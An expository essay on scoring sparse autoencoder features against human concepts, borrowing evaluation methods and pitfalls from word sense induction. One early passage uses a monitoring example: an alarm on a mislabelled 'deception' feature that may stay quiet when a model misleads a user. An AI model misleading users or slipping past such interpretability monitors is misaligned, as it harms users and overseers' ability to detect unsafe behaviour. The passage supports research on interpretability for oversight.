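# Scoring model features against human concepts with the methods of word sense induction

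## Word senses, model features and the problem of scoring them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers use to study the inner workings of a larger one. It takes the numbers that the larger network produces while processing an input and rewrites them as a combination of a few active units from a large set. Each unit is called a feature and is active on only some inputs. Researchers don't specify what the features should represent, so they have to work out afterwards whether a given feature corresponds to anything people have a name for, such as Arabic script or the astronomical meaning of "space".

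Computational linguists faced this problem first. Since the 1990s they have written programs that sort the uses of a word by meaning without a dictionary, a task called word sense induction (WSI). To test a program, they had to compare its groups with the senses in a dictionary. The groups were often finer or coarser than the dictionary senses, and the people who labelled the test sentences did not always agree. The scores that linguists devised, and the ways those scores went wrong, are directly relevant to scoring features.

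### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Interpreting this vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This is possible because few of the properties are present in any one input.

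If that is right, an activation vector is a sum of a few meaningful parts, and an SAE tries to recover them. It approximates the vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

Here b is a constant offset and M is the number of features. Each dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active on this token. The SAE computes fᵢ(x) by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x and replacing the result with zero if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error between x and its rewritten version, plus the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant that the researcher picks. This second term drives most activations to zero. A common variant instead keeps only the k largest activations. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They mostly studied an SAE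 with 4,096 features, though their largest had 131,072.

Neither of the two quantities involves meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure with three steps, which are sampling the model's activations, training the SAE on them, and interpreting the resulting features. Human concepts enter only in the last step. An interpretation is usually a short description that a person or another language model writes based on the inputs that activate the feature most.

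Such descriptions need to be accurate if people are to rely on them for safety. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says that describing a model's inner workings in plain language makes it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. If an engineer sets an alarm on a feature labelled "deception" that in fact responds to stories about con artists, the alarm will go off during harmless fiction and may stay quiet when the model misleads a user. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, point out that neither the design of an SAE nor the accuracy of its reconstructions guarantees that its features match concepts people find meaningful, so the match has to be measured.

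It has been hard to measure how well an SAE works. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether theirs was working, like test error elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they used a combination of reconstruction error, counts of how often features fire, toy models with known answers, and manual inspection of examples. Three years later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describe SAEs as a valuable tool, while *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that their features are often meaningful but that researchers still debate how well they work.

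### Grouping the uses of a word without a dictionary

The word "bank" can mean a business that holds money or the edge of a river. A dictionary lists these as separate senses, and a reader picks the right one from context without noticing. Ide and Véronis (1998) describe the automatic version of this, word sense disambiguation, as two steps. Someone first fixes a list of senses for each word, called the inventory, and a program then assigns each occurrence of the word to a sense on the list. An inventory taken from a general dictionary may lack the senses that a specialised field uses, and labelling enough sentences to train a program takes a lot of work.

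WSI doesn't use the list. The program receives sentences containing "bank" and has to sort them by meaning. *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (Schütze, 1998) is the classic version of this approach. It treats a sense as a cluster of similar contexts and measures similarity indirectly. For example, a sentence in which a bank approves a mortgage and another in which a bank cuts its rates share no informative word except "bank". But "mortgage" and "rates" both tend to occur near words like "loan" and "interest", so the method places the two sentences close together, far from one in which somebody fishes from a muddy bank.

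More recent programs use language models to measure similarity. Some cluster the vectors that a model produces for "bank" in each sentence. Others use the model to generate words that could replace "bank" and cluster those, assuming that the model will seldom suggest both "lender" and "shore" for the same sentence. In every case the output is a set of unnamed groups, and dictionary senses are used only to evaluate them.

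WSI is itself unsolved, so interpretability researchers can't simply copy a solution from it. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested older systems, several large language models and methods of their own on text with a natural mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words. None of the unsupervised methods beat putting all uses of each word in a single group. Interpretability researchers can still draw on the field's long experience of evaluating methods that can look better than they are.

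### The correspondence, and a table for "bank"

The two problems match up piece by piece.

| Word sense induction | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Instance: one occurrence of a word in a sentence | Instance: one token, sentence or image |
| Induced sense: a group of occurrences | Feature: a unit, with the inputs on which it is active |
| Dictionary sense | Human concept that annotators have labelled |

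In both columns, the bottom row is the answer key, and the evaluator measures how closely the middle row agrees with it. Nearly every score is computed from a contingency table, which counts how many instances fall in each pairing of found group and human label. The table below uses invented counts for 100 uses of "bank".

| | Financial institution | Edge of a river | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
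| Group 2 | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The grouping looks good when we read along the rows. Group 1 is pure, and the other two groups each contain only two instances from outside their main sense. Linguists call this property homogeneity, which means that each found group contains instances of only one human label. The grouping looks worse when we read down the columns, because the program has divided the financial sense between Groups 1 and 2. The larger share is 45 of the 70 financial uses, or 64%. This lowers completeness, which is high when all instances of one label fall in the same group.

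The table alone doesn't show whether the division is a mistake. Perhaps Group 1 contains sentences about lending and Group 2 contains sentences about buildings that people walk into or rob. Some dictionaries list the bank building as a separate sense. With such a dictionary, the financial column would become two columns and the same grouping would score much better. Splitting of this kind also causes trouble for features, as does the opposite, lumping, in which one group covers several senses.

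The table has to change for features, because several can be active on one token, and a table with a row for each feature would count that token several times. The usual remedy is a separate two-by-two table for each pair of feature and concept, which records whether the feature is active and whether the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues report part of such a table for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, roughly 620 times its base rate. The 81% covers only tokens where the feature is active, so it doesn't measure how much Arabic the feature misses. In a sample of text, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active on exactly those five.

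### Where the correspondence fails

The comparison is already imperfect in the Arabic example. A WSI program usually puts each use of a word in exactly one group, although a shared evaluation of WSI systems in 2013 let a use belong to several senses at once. Features overlap freely, and several of them may cover a concept together. In that case, no single row or column shows how well the SAE as a whole has captured Arabic.

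Features also vary in strength, whereas group membership is usually yes or no. When the Arabic feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, but when its activation is above 5, 98% are. A contingency table therefore requires a threshold for counting a feature as active, and the choice of threshold can make the same unit look like a mediocre detector or an excellent one. Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero. They argue that differences in strength can be ignored because a unit that represents different concepts at different strengths has not separated those concepts properly.

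The WSI program also works on "bank" alone, while a feature is exposed to the whole vocabulary. A feature may respond to riverbanks, deltas and shores alike, which no induced sense of "bank" could do, or it may follow a string of letters and ignore meaning. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that fires on sentences about the Amsterdam football club Ajax, a warship named Ajax and the hero of Greek myth. In WSI this would be a failure to separate three meanings. As a feature it might be a good detector of the name "Ajax", and whether it scores well depends on whether the list of concepts includes names. Another of their features fires on a sentence about software named Rosetta and on one about a school, Rosemont Elementary. The language model that wrote their labels called it "Rosetta & Rose Entities", which is accurate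 enough but probably doesn't match a concept anyone already had.

The difference with the largest practical effect is that a feature is inactive on most text, whereas every use of "bank" belongs to some group. Shin and Kim's SAE has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active on any one sentence, so the mean firing rate is one sentence in 384. The median feature fires on only about one in 100,000, or some 38 sentences in their corpus of 3.8 million. A random sample of 10,000 labelled sentences would, about nine times in ten, include none on which such a feature fires. Rarity also inflates raw agreement between features and labels. Since 99.87% of Bricken and colleagues' tokens are not Arabic, a feature that never fired would agree with the label "Arabic" 99.87% of the time.

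A further difference is that an induced sense only has to describe text well, whereas researchers want a feature to describe the model. Because an SAE learns from activations alone, a feature could in principle reflect a pattern in the training text that the model does not use, and the contingency table would be the same whether or not the model used it. Testing this requires an intervention, such as switching the feature off and observing the model's output.

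The two problems are most alike when a researcher studies how features respond to different uses of a single ambiguous word. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) do this with words like "space", which is the same token whether it means outer space or a gap between teeth. They distinguish polysemous words, which have several meanings, from polysemantic units in a model, which respond to several unrelated things.

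### Recovering senses from word vectors

The method behind SAEs was used in WSI before it was used in interpretability. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) studied word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. "Bank" has a single vector for all its uses, and they wanted to know what happened to the separate senses.

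To find out, they made an ambiguous word of their own. They took two unrelated words, with vectors v₁ and v₂, replaced both throughout the text with one invented word, and computed the vectors again. The invented word's vector came out close to a weighted sum of v₁ and v₂. Their theory gives the weights. If the first word is r times as common as the second, the new vector is approximately

(1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r)) v₁ + (1 − c₂ log(1 + r)) v₂

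where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Frequency enters only through a logarithm, so a rare sense keeps a larger weight in the sum than its share of the uses would suggest. The derivation assumes that hardly any words occur near both of the originals. That suits money and rivers. It suits the bank as a company and the bank as a building rather less, since those two uses have many neighbours in common.

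If a word's vector is a sum of sense vectors, it may be possible to separate them. Arora and colleagues tried to do so with sparse coding, which finds a set of directions from which any vector can be rebuilt using only a few. They used about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowed five per word. The equation is essentially the one for an SAE, with a word vector in place of a model's activations. Like features, the atoms are shared across the whole vocabulary. Each atom lies near words from a recognisable topic. For example, one is close to "boson", "massless" and "higgs", and another is close to "graph", "subgraph" and "bipartite". Arora and colleagues regarded their method as an algebraic counterpart of clustering.

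They then tested it with what they called a police lineup, using 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English. College students chose eight related words from dictionary entries to represent each sense. For "axe" as a tool, these included "handle", "split" and "wood". The algorithm was given a word and 20 of these senses, some belonging to the word and the others drawn at random from other words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were correct (its precision) and it found 75% of the true senses (its recall). Picking at random would give a precision of about 18% and a recall of about 20%. Graduate students in science and engineering took the same test, and the algorithm did about as well as the non-native English speakers among them.

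This is good evidence that the senses are present in the vector and that sparse coding can recover them, but weaker evidence that atoms correspond to senses one for one. The algorithm picks the two senses that best fit each atom, then returns the highest-scoring of these candidates. The test does not penalise several atoms for matching the same sense, and an atom that fits no sense tends to drop out of the final ranking. A contingency table would expose both problems. Random distractors are also easier to reject than a neighbouring sense of the same word would be.

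In a 2016 draft of the paper, competing WSI programs that cluster networks of co-occurring words did little better than chance in the lineup. Their groups were reasonably coherent as topics, but few matched a sense of the word in question. For the word "abstract", one stray group was "dog, dogs, breed". That group would have passed a test of whether a feature's top examples look alike.

WordNet had gaps too. The same draft used the atoms to find example sentences for "ring", and one of the top seven was about commutative rings in algebra, a meaning missing from WordNet. A strict comparison with WordNet would have marked it as an error.

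Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended sparse coding to the vectors that BERT, an early transformer language model, produces for words in context. Each occurrence of a word therefore had its own vector, as in WSI. One of the directions they learned responded most strongly to "left" in the sense of departing. At the input layer, its activations for the verb "left" were no different from those for other uses of the word, but by the fourth layer the two groups of activations were almost completely separate. A simple classifier using only this activation identified the verb with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech.

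That is an impressive result for a direction that nobody had trained to do the task. But the label in the test was "verb", while the direction was described as "leaving, exiting", and not every verb form of "left" has that meaning. One of the direction's top examples at the second layer is "what was left of this tropical depression", where "left" is a verb form that means "remaining". The score supports the claim that the direction separates verbs from the rest. Testing the description would have required labelling the verbs by sense.

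## Choosing the list of human concepts to score against

As the example of "left" shows, a score depends on the list of labels used to compute it. An evaluator has to choose that list before matching begins, and linguists who build word-sense tests have argued about the choice for decades.

### How an answer key is made

An answer key consists of an inventory and a set of instances that people have labelled using that inventory. The usual inventory for English word senses is WordNet. The best-known text labelled with WordNet senses is SemCor, which has about 250,000 words, with a sense assigned to every content word. The computational linguist Adam Kilgarriff reviewed SemCor and its alternatives in *Gold Standard Datasets for Evaluating Word Sense Disambiguation Programs* (1998), while looking for an answer key to use in a competition between programs.

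WordNet is widely used largely because it is free. In *Making Sense About Sense*, Ide and Wilks (2011) report the common complaints that its makers designed it to record similarities between words rather than to divide up the uses of each word, and that its distinctions are too fine. Switching to another dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because dictionaries differ in more than their level of detail. Oxford University Press publishes its main English dictionary in at least four sizes, and a shorter edition sometimes divides a word into different senses instead of selecting from those in the longer edition.

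Labelling adds further errors. Two annotators may disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, because the definitions are unclear, or because one of them made a mistake. SemCor's annotators at first had to accept WordNet as it stood, and they chose arbitrarily when they couldn't make sense of a distinction. The project then let them send corrections to WordNet's editors. A team in Singapore later labelled some of the same text with the same WordNet senses and agreed with SemCor only 57% of the time. A program that reproduced the Singapore labels perfectly would therefore score 57% against SemCor on the shared text. The Singapore team had picked very common and very ambiguous words, so agreement on ordinary vocabulary is probably higher.

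Keys for images have the same two parts. Klotz and colleagues scored SAEs on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, which cover the colour, shape and pattern of different parts of the bird. They also scored SAEs on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They found notably better matches on COCO, which they attribute to its shorter list of broader, more distinct categories. The images differ too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list. But the two scores clearly don't show that one SAE is more interpretable than the other.

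### Kilgarriff's argument against word senses

There may be no correct list of concepts to find. In *I don't believe in word senses*, an essay first published in 1997, Kilgarriff (2008) looked for a test that would settle whether two uses of a word share a sense. One of the better candidates puts both uses into one sentence, but it works best on words where the answer is already obvious. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean two fish or two medieval weapons, but not one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. It is much less clear whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" could mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food.

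Kilgarriff then considered how lexicographers produce senses. They collect occurrences of a word from a large body of text, sort them into groups, work out what each group has in common, and write a definition. This is word sense induction by hand. How finely they sort depends on who will use the dictionary. For "knife", one learners' dictionary separates the weapon from the cutlery, while another gives a single sense for any object with a blade.

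Lexicographers decide whether to include a group of citations in the dictionary as a sense based on how common it is and whether readers could guess it from the other senses. Kilgarriff found 715 occurrences of "handbag" and its variants in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words. Around 97% of the handbag citations refer to the ordinary bag. The rest include the handbag as a weapon, which writers often associate with Margaret Thatcher, and "handbag" as a genre of dance music. General dictionaries omit these uses mainly because they are rare, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would include the genre. Kilgarriff concludes that word senses exist only relative to a task.

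If he is right, a score against WordNet can't measure how well a program has found the senses of English, but it can still measure how well the program draws the distinctions that somebody needs. A program translating into French has to separate "drug" as a medicine (*médicament*) from "drug" as a narcotic (*drogue*), and for that purpose most occurrences of the word have a right answer.

In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation just one more NLP task?*, Wilks defends this kind of evaluation, arguing that trained people can label senses consistently, even when they apply different inventories to the same text. In his view, Kilgarriff's data on annotators showed only that most words have some contexts in which people can't choose a sense. Ide and Wilks accept that no word has an absolutely right number of senses, but they point out that programs reach about 95% accuracy on broad distinctions, such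 as "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine. Kilgarriff was the main organiser of Senseval, a shared evaluation of disambiguation programs, and Wilks wondered in print whether he had set it up to let the field discredit itself.

I think the reply succeeds, within limits.

When people label examples consistently, it shows that they can apply the list of concepts. That is enough for a fair test of the distinctions on the list, but it doesn't show that the list suits any other purpose. For example, a list of concepts describing birds' beaks and bellies can test whether an SAE separates what a birdwatcher would separate, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust a feature labelled "deception".

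### Three explanations for a low score

Even a list with a clear purpose has gaps. Wilks points out that annotators can't label a text in advance with senses missing from their list, and that writers keep producing new senses. This limits the score any program can reach. Broad categories reduce the problem. When somebody first called a person a "pig", no dictionary had that sense, but an annotator with a general category for humans could have labelled it correctly.

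A gap in the list affects features differently depending on whether scoring starts from the concepts or from the features. Klotz and colleagues find the features that best match each attribute and average the results over all the attributes, so a feature that tracks something unlisted is left out of the score. An evaluator who instead starts from the features and reports how many match a listed concept counts the same feature as a failure. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched features capture backgrounds or low-level visual properties that matter to the model, but they did not test this.

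A low score for a single feature has at least three possible explanations. In the invented example below, each listed attribute is present in 100 of 1,000 bird photographs.

| Photographs on which the feature is active | Best match on the list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of striped wings and 60 with nothing in common | Striped wing | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 100 of birds over water, 40 of them with hooked bills | Hooked bill | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
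| 400 of birds with yellow anywhere on them | Yellow throat | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |

The first feature is incoherent. The second is coherent but not on the list, and it partly matches "hooked bill" only because many seabirds have one. The third is on the list, but at a different level of detail. Klotz and colleagues give a similar example, in which "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might all share a feature for yellow.

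Looking at precision and recall separately helps with the yellow feature, because perfect recall with low precision suggests that the feature is broader than the concept. It doesn't help with the other two features, which have identical precision and recall. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to write a description of each feature without using the list, then check whether the description predicts when the feature is active on new photographs. "Birds over water" would pass this check, but no simple description of the incoherent feature would.

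Word sense induction produces many coherent groups that match nothing on an existing list. Herman's *Automatic Detection of Word Sense Shift from Corpus Data* applied it to about 12 billion tokens of English web text from 2023 to 2025 to find senses that were becoming more common. Emerging senses may be missing from dictionaries, so an annotator instead judged the 100 top-ranked words from each of six versions of the method, and found 22 to 28 of each 100 interesting. The annotator put changes they didn't understand in the same category as uninteresting ones, so we can't tell from these counts how many groups were incoherent.

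Herman also warns that induced groups mix differences in meaning with differences in topic, genre and register. A group containing the sports-page uses of a word may be coherent, though it would not be listed as a separate sense in a dictionary. A feature for the same group could be useful in a language model, because genre helps to predict the next word.

Adding a missing concept for every unmatched feature will raise the score automatically. Senseval's plan avoided this problem. Annotators could revise dictionary entries that didn't fit the text, and the organisers would publish the final entries before releasing the test sentences. The revisions were therefore based on the text, not on the output of the competing programs. An evaluator who adds "over water" after seeing the feature should at least test the match on new photographs and report it separately. A good result would show that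 the feature is coherent, but not that the SAE found a concept somebody had specified beforehand.

### Concept lists made by language models

Language models can write long lists of concepts cheaply, and Klotz and colleagues suggest using vision-language models to generate attributes so that evaluators depend less on manual annotation. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two lists to explore SAEs with about 65,000 features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. People compiled the first list, which has 1,448 concepts in categories such as food and mammals. A language model helped compile the second, which has 1,683 academic subjects from eight disciplines.

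Yan and colleagues' tool retrieves a feature when a language model's explanation of it is similar enough to the name of the concept, without using labelled instances. This is a reasonable way to browse a large collection, which is what they built it for, but it would be a poor way to score features. If an explanation is wrong, the match will be wrong too, and they acknowledge this dependence. The names on the list can also be ambiguous. A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News, so the list itself needed some word sense disambiguation.

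The two lists also produced different patterns for the same model. With the everyday concepts, the retrieved features formed a dense cluster in the early layers, separated into two large clusters in the middle layers, and came together again later. With the academic subjects, they stayed relatively clustered throughout. Yan and colleagues think this is because academic subjects are abstract and harder to separate. The patterns are only suggestive, because they come from two-dimensional maps that distort distances. Still, a researcher who used only one list could easily have attributed to the model a pattern that came from the list.

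If one language model writes the concepts and a similar model writes the explanations, the concepts and explanations may match partly because both models tend to use the same words. Human labels on a sample of instances would provide an independent check.

### Selection bias in test sets

A good inventory can still produce a misleading test if the evaluator picks unusual items from it. Mosolova and colleagues criticise the standard WSI test sets on these grounds. The 2010 set has 100 words with an average of 3.79 senses each, and a 2025 set has 25 ambiguous words per language. Unambiguous words are useful in a WSI test because the program, unlike one that is given the inventory, has to discover that they have only one sense and can get this wrong. A program that divided every word into four groups would produce about the right number of groups for the average word in the 2010 set, and that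 set would not show that the program also divides words with a single sense.

Such words are common. Kilgarriff counted 21,918 nouns that occur more than 50 times in the British National Corpus, and 11,585 of them, or 53%, had at most one sense according to the dictionary figures he used. The program with four groups would wrongly divide all of these. But they make up only about 10% of noun occurrences, so how much this lowered the program's score would depend on whether the evaluator counted words or occurrences. Kilgarriff proposed a sample of 200 nouns, with 45 from this group, partly to find out how often apparently simple words are used in unusual ways.

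To get a more natural mix, Mosolova and colleagues drew words at random from those that occur at least twice in SemCor. These words have about 1.9 senses on average. On this test, no unsupervised method beat putting all of a word's uses in one group. The test still relies on WordNet, and they leave to future work the task of combining natural sampling with a key that doesn't depend on one fixed inventory, as the ShadowSense dataset attempts.

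Concept lists for features can be biased in the same way. To test how features respond to edited images, Klotz and colleagues chose bird attributes that were frequent and confidently labeled. Their final set covers 43 of the 312 attributes. This makes the edits easier to check, but the results may not hold for rare or subtle attributes. Yan and colleagues recommend starting from curated concepts, partly to avoid noisy or low-quality features. This makes sense for exploration, but a score calculated only on the retrieved features would leave out many of the features most likely to be incoherent.

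The bias is strongest when researchers choose concepts because they expect to find features for them. Someone who has already seen a feature for Arabic script and then adds "Arabic" to the list has almost guaranteed a match. Adding concepts for which nobody has a particular reason to expect a feature would be the equivalent of including single-sense words in a word sense induction test. An evaluator could fix the list before training the SAE and report every concept that has no good match. The evaluator could also draw features at random and check the unmatched ones for coherence, to find features that the list has no concept for.

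## Turning feature activations into matches with concepts

Once the list is fixed, the evaluator has activation strengths for every feature and yes-or-no labels for every concept. Before scoring, the evaluator must decide which instances belong to each feature, and then which features to compare with each concept. Either decision can change which SAE scores best.

### Which instances belong to a feature

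Suppose three features are active on a sentence about a bank raising its interest rates, with strengths of 6.0, 5.5 and 0.2. An evaluator could assign the sentence only to the strongest feature, to every feature above some threshold, or to all three in proportion to their strengths.

Keeping only the strongest feature puts each instance in exactly one group, so any score designed for ordinary clusters will work. The first shared evaluation of WSI programs used this rule. Agirre and Soroa (2007) explain in *Semeval-2007 Task 02* that programs could give each use of a word a weight for every induced sense, but the direct comparison with human labels considered only the sense with the highest weight. This did no harm, because no program gave any use more than one sense. With an SAE, the rule would discard almost all the active features. The second feature in the example, at 5.5, would count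 as absent. In Shin and Kim's SAE, where 32 features are active on every sentence, the rule would ignore 31 of them. A general feature that is usually a little weaker than some more specific one would usually count as absent.

Most evaluations of features use a threshold instead, often zero. Klotz and colleagues use zero, as do *SPARC* (2025), which looks for concepts shared between different models, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features. A zero threshold treats activations of 6.0 and 0.2 alike, so for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature it would mix the reliable strong activations with the unreliable weak ones.

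The effect of a zero threshold also depends on the type of SAE. In SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, it counts the k selected features as on and all others as off, even if some of the others had positive activations before the selection, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). Whether a feature counts as active on an image can therefore depend on how strongly other features respond to the same image.

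A higher threshold removes weak activations, but researchers have to choose it. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a model of protein sequences and compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. They scaled each feature's activations to between 0 and 1 by dividing them by the feature's largest value over 50,000 proteins. For each feature-concept pair, they tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one with the highest F1. *ProtSAE* (2025) searches eight thresholds in a similar way. Searching over thresholds is fairer to a feature that is selective only when it is strongly active. But the same feature can end up with different thresholds for different concepts, and each extra threshold increases the chance of a match by luck.

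Reducing activations to yes or no makes their averages easier to interpret. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses features to describe large collections of text. The average of a yes-or-no feature over a collection is the proportion of texts that contain the concept, while an average activation strength, such as 2.7, has no such direct interpretation.

### Graded membership in SemEval-2013

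Linguists have also tried keeping the strengths. *SemEval-2013 Task 13* (Jurgens and Klapaftis, 2013), from the series of shared evaluations that grew out of Senseval, describes a test in which a use could have several senses, each weighted by how well it applied. In a sentence beginning "I ask because", for instance, "ask" could mean putting a question or addressing a person. The test covered 4,664 uses of 50 words, labelled with WordNet senses. Four teams entered nine systems, seven of which induced their own senses and could also weight them. The organisers therefore needed scores that could compare two sets of weighted, overlapping groups.

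One of their scores is fuzzy B-cubed. Ordinary B-cubed measures, for each instance, how far its neighbours in one grouping are also its neighbours in the other. With weights, being neighbours becomes a matter of degree. For two uses i and j in a grouping X, the formula is

C(i, j, X) = Σ (1 − |wₖ(i) − wₖ(j)|)

where wₖ(i) is the weight of use i in group k, and the sum runs over every group that contains i or j. The evaluator calculates C once for the program's groups and once for the annotators' senses. Precision for the pair is the smaller of the two values divided by the program's value, and recall is the smaller value divided by the annotators'. Averaging over the neighbours of each use, and then over all uses, gives overall precision and recall, and the final score is their harmonic mean.

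For example, the annotators might label two uses of "bank" as purely financial, so that C for the annotators is 1. The program gives the first use weights of 0.8 in Group 1 and 0.2 in Group 2, and gives the second use weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The weights differ by 0.2 in each group, so C for the program is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Recall for this pair is 1, but precision is 1/1.6, or about 0.63, because the program puts both uses in two groups when they share only one sense.

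Under this formula, a group that only one of the two uses belongs to, with a weight of just 0.1, still adds 0.9 to the sum, almost as much as a group they fully share. This matters little for a word with three or four senses, but an SAE with dozens of weakly active features on each input could get most of its C from such groups. Anyone applying the score to features should probably remove faint activations first.

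The organisers' other score is fuzzy normalised mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one labelling reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The ordinary version assumes that each instance has one label. *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) describes an established way to avoid this assumption, which is to treat every group as a separate yes-or-no variable. Jurgens and Klapaftis replace yes and no with ten ranges of weight, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each pairing of an induced group with a sense, they estimate how often each combination of ranges occurs, which gives a ten-by-ten table instead of a two-by-two one. They calculate the entropies from those frequencies and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1.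 This method loses differences within a range, so it treats weights of 0.31 and 0.39 as identical.

Jurgens and Klapaftis intended the two scores to complement each other. Fuzzy B-cubed averages over uses, so it reflects how common each sense is, while fuzzy mutual information compares groups. Neither is enough alone, because a useless solution can beat the best system on it. The best system scored 0.483 on fuzzy B-cubed, but putting all uses of a word in one group scored 0.623. The best system scored 0.065 on fuzzy mutual information, but giving every use its own group scored 0.071. Each of these solutions scored zero on the other measure. Jurgens and Klapaftis concluded that the systems had avoided both extremes, which is true, though 0.065 is close to zero.

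Annotators rarely needed the weights, since at most 12% of uses had more than one sense (the average was 1.12). Most of the sense-inducing systems gave each use five to seven WordNet senses after conversion, perhaps because the trial data had contained many more uses with several senses. When the organisers scored the single-sense uses separately and kept only each system's strongest answer, the best system reached an F1 of 0.641, compared with 0.569 for putting every use in one group. Graded membership keeps the most information, but it helps only if the answer key has reliable grades too, and most concept datasets for features have yes-or-no labels.

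### One feature for each concept

The simplest way to pair features with concepts is to calculate F1 for every pair and give each concept its best feature. SemEval-2007 scored induced senses this way for 100 words from the *Wall Street Journal*. It gave each dictionary sense the F1 of its best group, then averaged these scores, weighted by how common each sense was. In the earlier table for "bank", the financial sense matches Group 1 with an F1 of 0.78, and the river sense matches Group 3 with 0.93. The financial sense has 70 uses and the river sense has 30, so the weighted average is 0.83.

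No system in the competition beat the 78.9% scored by putting all uses of each word in a single group. The closest system scored 78.7% and produced only 1.32 groups per word on average.

Manandhar and Klapaftis (2009) set out the rules for the next competition in *SemEval-2010 Task 14*, where they objected that this score ignores whatever is left over after matching. They compared two imaginary programs on 2,100 uses of a word with three senses. The cells below give the number of uses with senses A, B and C.

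| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 500, 100, 100 | 500, 0, 200 |
| Group 2 | 100, 500, 100 | 200, 500, 0 |
| Group 3 | 100, 100, 500 | 0, 200, 500 |

Both programs score 0.714, because every sense has 500 of its 700 uses in its best group. Yet the second program's groups contain two senses each instead of three, and each sense is split between two groups instead of three. They then imagined adding a fourth group to the second program, containing 50 further uses of sense A and nothing else. Sense A is still matched to Group 1, so the new group's purity doesn't raise the score. It falls slightly, to 0.706, because Group 1 now covers a smaller share of sense A.

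One-to-one matching leaves far more unmatched when it is applied to features. Klotz and colleagues' largest SAEs have 4,096 features to match with CUB's 312 attributes. At most 312 of those features can be matched, so at least 92% have no influence on the score. *SynthSAEBench* matches in the opposite direction. It finds the best true feature for each SAE feature and averages over the SAE, so the score leaves out any true feature that no SAE feature matches.

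One-to-one matching also penalizes a feature that covers only part of a concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that such a feature can correlate weakly with the concept even if it never fires outside it. In an extreme case found by Simon and Zou, a feature fires on two positions within a stretch of protein called the tyrosine recombinase domain. It made no false detections on the 45 such domains in their test set, but each domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011. They chose to calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it, while still calculating precision by amino acid. This raises the feature's F1 from about 0.02 to 1.00. The change is sensible for detecting domains, but the new score no longer shows whether the feature marks where a domain begins and ends.

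### Learning the mapping from labelled examples

SemEval-2007 had a second evaluation that allowed several groups to stand for the same sense. The organisers split the labelled uses into 22,281 for learning a mapping from groups to senses and 4,851 for testing it. They used the first part to estimate the probability that a use in a given group had each sense. They then labelled each test use by multiplying the program's weight for each group by these probabilities, adding up the results for each sense, and choosing the sense with the highest total.

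For "bank", this maps Groups 1 and 2 to the financial sense and Group 3 to the river sense. If the same proportions held in new text, 96 of every 100 uses would get the right sense. That is higher than the best-match score of 0.83 because the mapping does not penalize the program for splitting the financial sense into two groups.

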